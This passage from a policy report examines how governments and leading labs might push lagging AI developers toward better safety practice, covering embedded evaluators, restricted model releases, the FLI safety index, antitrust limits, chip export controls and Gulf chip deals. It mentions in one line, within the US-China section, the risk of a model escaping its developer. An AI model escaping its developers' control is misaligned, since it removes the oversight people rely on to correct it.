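Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can suppress a finding just because it is unflattering, but readers may still see little of the evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss,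 so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expected evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also expected evaluators to apply for jobs at Anthropic if the employees sitting next to them earned five times as much.

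METR's refusal of payment answers part of this criticism, but METR still needs good relations with companies, and it acknowledged that this need had shaped the earlier pilot. It had contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. If METR needs the companies more than they need it, it lacks the leverage to demand better practices from them.

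The threat of withdrawal works best on a company that has already advertised its evaluators. If METR left Anthropic in protest, Anthropic would have to explain why. A developer that never wanted evaluators would lose nothing if they left, so someone else would have to reward it for accepting them or penalise it for refusing. SpaceXAI is the obvious laggard to try this with, because Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal and the company has signed the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. A government department could, for example, renew SpaceXAI's contract only if independent evaluators remained in place and could publish their findings.

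### Access to the strongest models

In 2026 the two leading American developers released some of their most capable models to selected users first. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter that let Anthropic supply Claude Mythos 5, a model that officials feared could help with cyberattacks. More than 100 companies and institutions gained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and shared information about those partners with the government.

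A restricted release gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally strong tool. The vetting is meant to improve safety, but it assesses how users will behave with this model. A hospital or bank can therefore qualify without developing any AI, and publishing a safety framework does not qualify a developer for access.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve, including China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says these companies may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names Alibaba as one company the ban could affect. The ban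 also covers foreign subsidiaries, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) links this to Anthropic's wish to stop an American adversary from advancing in AI.

Anthropic also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train outside models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026).

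| Restriction | What decides access | Could a laggard qualify by improving its safety practices? |
|---|---|---|
| Early release of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Whether the government and the developer trust the user | No |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies | Ownership | No |
| Limits on training with a model's outputs | What the user does with the answers | No |

These restrictions may serve national security, but they give a developer with weak safety practices no reason to improve them. Alibaba could hire a large safety team and still be barred because it is Chinese-owned. The ban on Chinese-owned companies is therefore best understood as an attempt to deny them AI capabilities.

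Companies could write a safety condition into such rules, but a general offer of model access would probably be a poor bargain. Alibaba and DeepSeek build strong models, so access to an American model is worth less to them than to a company without strong models. A provider can close an account the same day, but the developer keeps whatever it has already learned from the model's answers.

A narrower offer avoids much of this problem. A leading company could use its model to look for ways to make a laggard's model misbehave, then share the results without giving the laggard an account. The laggard would get expert testing but few outputs worth copying. It could still use the results to build a better product, as it could with any evaluation.

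### Forum membership and government contracts

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to attaching a safety condition to a benefit, since it asks applicants for a documented safety record. At the end of 2024, its members included four of the companies that the Future of Life Institute grades (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) but none of the five laggards. Members can exchange safety information and help shape standards, which would be most useful to a developer that already takes safety seriously. An unwilling developer loses few customers by staying outside, and regulators may apply the members' standards to it anyway. Membership would matter more if large buyers preferred members, although that would also raise the antitrust risk.

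Government contracts are worth far more money. The US Defense Department could have made its AI contracts depend on safety practices. But in July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, the department gave the company a contract with the same ceiling as those it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In January 2026, two days after Indonesia blocked Grok over sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would operate on the department's networks, the Associated Press reported. In terms of the compliance condition, xAI had about the same chance of a contract whether or not it took safety seriously.

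A contract would suit conditional engagement well because the buyer pays over several years, can stop paying, and can ask for evidence before each renewal. This could work on Mistral too, because it wants defence partnerships in Europe. However, a defence ministry may care more about performance and freedom of use than about the developer's safety tests.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes a careful company can improve its rivals without any formal bargain, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect.

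This mechanism rewards good practice without anyone having to organise it. Amodei thinks it is strongest when the careful company leads the industry, because a leading company has more of what recruits and customers want. He acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, which adds to the danger.

Some of the evidence supports him. By METR's count, safety frameworks had spread from Anthropic to eleven other companies by December 2025. Altman quickly matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, and OpenAI signed agreements within about two months. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI attributed the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Seoul commitments and new laws also help explain why the frameworks spread.

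The Future of Life Institute's index provides a rough test of whether these incentives influence developers with weak safety practices. It graded seven developers in three successive editions, beginning with the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
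| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average of the top three | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Average of the other four | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores moved closer to Anthropic's over the year, which fits Amodei's argument. The average of the other four rose at first, although xAI's score fell slightly, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) described promising signs that some of them might close the gap. By July 2026, their average had returned almost exactly to its starting level. Of the four, only Meta improved in both later editions.

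The institute changed some indicators between editions, so small changes in score mean little. It also cautioned in 2025 that its grades reward self-governance and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. Even so, these figures show little sign of an influence strong enough to improve the weakest companies. That influence may depend on companies competing for the same people and customers. Few engineers in Hangzhou will turn down DeepSeek for Anthropic. But xAI recruits in the same market as Anthropic and its score fell the most, so competition for talent was not enough on its own.

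Critics also doubt the motives behind the race. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but argued that his proposals all benefited Anthropic, and that the company could revise them when they became inconvenient. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that big American developers were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threatened their business. A company can profit from addressing a real risk, but a laggard that suspects a commercial motive is less likely to be persuaded by the leader's example. A government-backed standard would face less of this suspicion.

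### When competitors exclude a rival together

Under American law, a company can usually choose its own customers, but an agreement among competitors to shut out a rival may be an illegal group boycott. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could face this problem if they agreed to cut off every developer without a safety framework.

A safety motive does not make such an agreement legal. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply customers who used it. It alleged that the tests were not objective and that competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's claim that it could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public.

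Courts tend to be more tolerant of standards that are objective and open to everyone. Leading AI companies would therefore face less legal risk if an independent body wrote the safety standard and each company decided for itself whether to deal with developers that failed it. They would face even less if the government imposed a rule instead.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The suit concerns a slowdown rather than the exclusion of a rival, and its claims are unproven, but it may make company lawyers wary of any joint plan.

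Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for companies that want to share test results or agree on common methods. A joint refusal to supply a competitor is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, so companies would probably want explicit legal protection before trying it.

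### When governments exclude developers for other reasons

Governments can also exclude developers for reasons other than weak safety practices. In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Washington normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

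Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public position. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different statute, while it heard the case. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether the blacklisting was lawful.

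The Commerce Department acted for a different reason, fearing that foreign military intelligence services might misuse Anthropic's newest models. It issued an export control order on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. A fortnight later, the government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Fable 5 was still restricted at that point (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

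Both actions hit the company that ranks first in the safety index, but they would affect a laggard's incentives differently. In the conditional offer from the compliance condition, a developer has a 0.9 chance of access if it complies and a 0.3 chance if it does not. Access is worth 100 and compliance costs 30, so the incentive to comply is 60. If the government might also cut off any developer, careful or not, with a probability of 0.3, both chances shrink by 30% and the incentive falls to 42. The developer still complies because the incentive exceeds the cost of 30.

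Suppose instead that the government cuts off half of the developers that keep safety limits and none of those that drop them. The chance of access after complying falls to 0.45, while the chance without complying stays at 0.3. The incentive is then only 15, and the developer does not comply. An order like the Commerce Department's, which is based on what a model can do, makes a safety offer less attractive. A blacklisting like the Pentagon's can make the offer fail, because the developer loses access for keeping its own restrictions.

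## What has been gained by denying chips, and by selling them on conditions?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China, and since 2024 it has backed large conditional deals with buyers in the Persian Gulf. The restrictions have left Chinese developers short of computing power, though their best models trail American ones by only months. Gulf buyers have accepted demanding terms, including the removal of Chinese equipment. But neither policy made access to chips depend on testing models for severe risks, so nobody yet knows whether controlling that access can improve developers' safety practices.

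### What the rules ask of China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. It said it would refuse most applications. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made slower versions that stayed just within the limits. A year later the bureau tightened the limits, which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described as closing loopholes in the original rules. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Policy has since changed direction several times.

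| Date | Change | Reason or condition officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for top chips and chipmaking tools | Keep them from China's military and supercomputers |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to Nvidia's slower chips and to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Close loopholes |
| December 2024 | New controls on advanced memory and more tools | Make it harder for China to produce advanced chips |
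| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 | Conditions on supply, volume, security and users |
| November 2026 | Licences required to supply foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Make it harder for those companies to train advanced models |

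In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in countries of concern. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, likewise says the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

The January rule comes closest to a conditional offer. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can get case-by-case review if they certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and that China will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have. The chips must not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment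 to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but nobody has to test the models that the buyer trains on them.

The November rule deals with Chinese developers that rent American chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips. That is a little more than a third of the number of chips DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely smuggling routes.

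Officials review applications under the November rule case by case, so they could take safety into account. But they justify the rule by citing weapons, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. They exempt the recommender systems that online shops and social media use because these pose less of a threat, not because the companies running them are careful.

In January 2025, a few weeks before Zhipu's safety framework was due under the Seoul commitments, the US Bureau of Industry and Security put the company on the Entity List, an export blacklist, for helping to modernise China's military. A listed company can petition for removal, but the bureau does not publish steps that would guarantee it. Zhipu might have missed the deadline anyway, but publishing a framework would not have answered the bureau's objection.

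These rules are a form of capability denial. They offer no chips in return for better safety practice, so they provide little evidence about whether isolation improves conduct. DeepSeek's failing grades under them are therefore not evidence against an exclusion with stated conditions that DeepSeek could meet to end it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Denying chips was meant to hold back Chinese AI, and it should be judged by whether it has. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

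Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the United States only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. They probably understate that gap, since leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. Factors other than chips also matter. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, although Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford.

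The gap in computing power is much wider. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Its scenarios start with the United States about six times ahead. So a large advantage in hardware has produced a lead of only months. Chinese developers have made their training more efficient, learned from published research and in some cases trained on American models' answers.

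The controls may have held Chinese developers back by more than the remaining gap of a few months. That gap persists despite everything those developers have done to get round the controls, and without the controls they might have caught up or moved ahead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses, reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) that the industry analyst Xiang Ligang expected the gap between the two countries' top models to persist "for quite some time", citing the cost of large training clusters.

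A delay of a few months can improve safety if somebody uses the time. For example, if a closed American model can find dangerous software flaws, defenders have perhaps half a year to fix them before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chip controls are stricter on paper than in practice. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China over the whole period of the controls. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to a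 million chips.

Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of this mismatch has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so a server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. But the total is uncertain, because the trade category includes ordinary servers and SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimate rather than publishing it.

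Enforcement has been patchy. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* to clarify that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences too, a requirement that had existed since November 2023. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. The department blacklisted Megaspeed only in late November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal.

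The November rule seems to have had a quick effect because companies did more than it required. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. Banks react similarly when a country is added to the money-laundering grey list. The halt may hurt many customers with no connection to China, and it could end once companies understand the licensing process. The rule also leaves gaps. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

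Every smuggled chip makes the target less dependent on chips that a sender would sell with safety conditions. Enforcement against smuggling therefore matters as much to those who want to sell chips on conditions as to those who want to withhold them.

### Does denial use up the lever?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export controls push China to build its own chips. He says that if Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, they would stay dependent on American technology, and Washington would keep its influence over them. In his view, blocking those sales gives Huawei a large market without its strongest competitor, and Washington eventually loses that influence.

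Recent developments in China partly support him. By late November 2026, Nvidia had halted shipments of its Hopper chips, which include the H200. Tao quotes an analyst who expected Chinese companies that had planned to run their models on the H200 to change plans, and who thought a long halt would speed up the move to domestic chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro can already run on several Huawei systems. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, raised its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million wafers in standard units. Most of those wafers become ordinary chips, however, so the figure is a poor measure of AI chip production.

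However, China wanted to replace American chips well before 2022. Under its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, it aimed to make far more of its semiconductors at home. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Selling chips to China evidently does not ensure that it will remain dependent on them.

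A ban on Nvidia's chips helps Chinese chipmakers a great deal if they lack customers, but less if they lack the machines to make advanced chips, because extra orders would then mostly add to the backlog. At present, the evidence points more to a shortage of machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The Chinese analyst in Tao's article also named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck. Over a longer period the two shortages are harder to separate, because revenue from customers who cannot buy from Nvidia pays for research into better tools.

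Rhodium Group compared two policies. Under a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. Under a strict policy, it stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws licences for the H200. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

| Policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
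|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

If policy has no effect on how fast Chinese chip production grows, strict policy gives the United States a wider lead in both columns. If Huang is completely right, and production grows quickly under strict policy and slowly under transactional policy, the lead is five times under either. So even on the assumption least favourable to strict policy, denial does no worse than selling by 2030. It could do worse later, because China would keep its stronger chip industry and American companies would have given up years of sales. These are forecasts, and Rhodium considers a muddled policy between the two more likely than either.

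Supporters of strict controls also defend them on safety grounds. Many researchers expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can build their own successors without human help. Anthropic and others say that American companies can slow down at that stage only if controls slow China too. A lead does make it easier to slow down. But in 2025 and 2026, leading American companies weakened their pledges to pause while they already had a large lead in computing power, so there is no reason to expect that a larger lead would make them careful without some further commitment.

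### What the Gulf states agreed to

Conditional sales have a shorter record. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates chaired by the country's national security adviser. American officials had feared that G42's Chinese partners would get access to American technology, and they helped shape the deal.

G42 agreed to remove Huawei and other Chinese equipment from its operations and to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, drawn up with the US and UAE governments, that covered security, customer screening and responsible use of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. According to Reuters, Microsoft could impose financial penalties for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

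| Date | Buyer | What it could get | What it accepted | How the terms are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | G42 | Investment and access to American computing through Microsoft | Remove Chinese equipment, screen customers, protect technology | Microsoft's board seat and contractual penalties |
| May 2025 | United Arab Emirates | Reportedly up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Prevent diversion, align security rules with Washington's, invest in American data centres | American companies run most of the computing |
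| November 2025 | G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each | Security and reporting requirements | Reports to the Commerce Department |

The 2024 deal had most of the features that helped in Libya. The US government wanted something specific, G42 could comply and stay in business, and China had no comparable chips to offer in large numbers. In December 2023, four months before the deal, G42's chief executive said the company was already phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Members of Congress had also been pressing for an investigation of G42, so the offer came with an implied threat.

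An inspector can see whether Huawei equipment has been removed, but finding out who is actually using a rented chip is much harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers methods the United States could introduce in about a year. It divides checks on chips into three kinds: whether the chips are still where they should be, whether their users are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. All three would help enforce a security agreement, but none would show whether a developer had properly tested its model.

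One comparison suggests that these deals may have improved safety practices anyway. G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute both signed the Seoul commitments. G42, which depended on American partners and was seeking more chips, published a safety framework by the deadline, while the institute had not published one by the end of 2025. Microsoft also had its own framework to offer as a model. But two organisations are too few to show that the deal made the difference, and none of its public terms required G42 to publish anything.

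The Biden administration tried to turn this kind of bargain into a general system. In 2024 it began letting data centres in some countries get advance approval to receive chips if, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they met high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended licensing to most of the world. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it put countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that the rule's stated aims included giving access to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations". In practice the requirements were about protecting chips and model weights from theft and diversion.

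The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. A data centre operator that had spent money preparing to qualify would have gained little from it. The Gulf approvals of 2025 replaced published rules with individual deals, made partly in exchange for investment in the United States. Individual deals are quicker to negotiate, but other buyers cannot easily tell how to get the same treatment. A government that wants the investment is also less likely to withdraw the chips over a breach.

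Advice to the government has had a similar emphasis. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommended continuing the partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power. Those safeguards would not require a Saudi developer to check whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

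### Proposals to tie chips to safety

Several researchers have proposed making safety the condition. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation to certify that states regulate AI properly. It would assess governments and leave them to regulate their own companies, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a system in which a company in a certified country would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Cloud providers could refuse to serve a company without a licence.

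The scheme relies mainly on trade restrictions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests that certified states should ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. To be certified, a state would have to apply such restrictions itself, which would discourage members from quietly trading with outsiders. But companies now use AI in so much of their work that the ban could cover a large share of a country's exports, and customs officers could rarely tell which model had helped to design a product. A threat to impose such a costly ban would be hard to believe, especially against China. Controlling chip sales is more practical because few companies make chips.

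O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, puts chips at the centre. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, noted that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. He proposed that they make three commitments:

1. Each member regulates its own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes.
2. The countries that gain most from AI share the benefits, for example through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
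3. Members keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous models from states that stay outside and could undercut the rules.

A central body would write the standards, and inspectors and other members would check whether governments applied them. A government that failed to apply them could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware. Unlike the chip controls on China, this arrangement would give excluded states terms for returning, since O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the rules. He left open whether non-democracies could join.

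O'Keefe also saw that generosity could backfire if a state joined, collected chips and model weights, and then left with both. Suppliers of civilian nuclear technology faced the same problem.

Heim and colleagues suggested a narrower club, in which countries would get advanced chips only if they made their cloud providers oversee large AI projects. They compared this to access to the American banking system, which depends partly on a country's compliance with anti-money-laundering standards. They also warned that the club could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners remained ahead in chips.

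Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas Trager's organisation would certify governments. Direct monitoring suits a country with one careful developer and one careless one, because the agency could tell them apart, but it intrudes more on national secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an international treaty body and a national regulator need quite different things from chip-based monitoring, so technology built for domestic use might not satisfy a foreign rival.

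These proposals would put little pressure on the low-scoring developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. SpaceXAI is American, and a club led by the United States is unlikely to deny chips to an American company unless the US government first decides to regulate it. O'Keefe acknowledged that governments may be lenient with their national champions. Mistral is already subject to European law, and France, where it is based, would probably be a founding member. The club would have most influence over countries such as the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which want many chips and make few of their own. It could still help by stopping careless developers from moving there. Its influence over DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would depend on whether China joined.

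### How much would a safety condition be worth to China?

The Rhodium scenarios allow a rough estimate of how much Chinese companies would gain from access to American computing, and therefore how much a sender could ask for in return. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power in 2030 under either policy. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, Chinese companies have about 6 units under strict policy and 20 under transactional policy, so access to American technology supplies about 14 of the 20, or 70%. If production grows quickly, they have 20 units under strict policy and 33 under transactional policy, so access supplies about 13 of the 33, or 40%.

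The calculation is crude, because the American total might differ between the policies and some American chips would remain in China under either policy. Still, it suggests that control over chips will provide a lot of leverage in 2030 even if China's chip industry does well. Heim and colleagues' worry that the club might lose that control is justified in the long run, but probably not within the next few years.

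The transactional scenario would also be a better way to impose conditions than the January rule on the H200, because rented computing power is easier to take back than a shipped chip. Washington could, for instance, use the existing licensing system to let a Chinese developer rent computing power above the November rule's threshold for six months at a time, on condition that independent evaluators test each new model before release. A developer that refused testing could still use smaller amounts.

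Selling chips also makes the lagging developers more capable. By the same calculation, Chinese companies would have more than three times as much computing power as under strict policy if domestic chip production grows slowly, and about 1.7 times as much if it grows quickly. Thorough testing before release might be worth that increase to a sender who fears accidents and careless open-weight releases more than Chinese power, but a safety framework that nobody follows would not be. A sender who mainly fears Chinese military use should not accept this exchange, since a well-tested model can be just as useful to an army.

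It is also unclear whether Beijing would allow it. Rhodium Group describes the Chinese government as trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, even if this somewhat disadvantages its own developers. Chinese companies would have to trust Washington to keep the computing available as long as they met the terms, after four years in which it banned, allowed and restricted chips for reasons unrelated to how they tested their models. Both scenarios require the United States to close off indirect access to the chips first, because a developer that can rent the same chips through an intermediary in Malaysia has no reason to accept an evaluator.

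## Can rivals cooperate on AI safety while one denies the other technology?

Rivals can cooperate on safety while one denies the other technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for most of the Cold War. From 1949, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom. While those controls were in force, the two countries set up a crisis hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. The United States and China have begun something similar with AI. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, and in November the United States tightened its chip controls just before their leaders met again. So far they have agreed only on small steps that each government wants for its own reasons, and none of these requires a Chinese developer to test its models.

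### The argument for doing both

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". This is the last step of his plan for slowing AI development. The earlier steps are to place outside evaluators inside each company and to set common limits for companies in democracies. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues more broadly that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules.

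The size of the American lead connects the two halves of the plan. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If American companies lead by six months and need a year to make their next models safe, they can take six months on their own, but for the rest they need Chinese developers to slow down too. Export controls lengthen the time American companies can take alone, and an agreement would provide the rest.

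But the plan gives China little reason to agree. If the controls stay in place whatever Chinese developers do about safety, q1 and q0 in the compliance condition are equal, and the controls give those developers no incentive to comply. Washington cannot offer the chips as a reward without giving up the controls. China would therefore have to cooperate for its own reasons. It has some, since a model that escapes its developer or helps a terrorist build a weapon would threaten Beijing too. Those reasons may be enough for China to agree to a hotline. A slowdown would be much harder to agree to, because a country that is behind would be giving up its chance to catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in strength when they limited their missiles in 1972, and both gave something up.

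Talks can be useful to the country denying the technology even if they produce no agreement. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue safety talks would show Washington how far Chinese AI has advanced and where it is vulnerable. Because that argument is public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

### Do the controls poison the talks?

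China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan reported that the state newspaper Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers who agreed. One of them, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Some American critics agree. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

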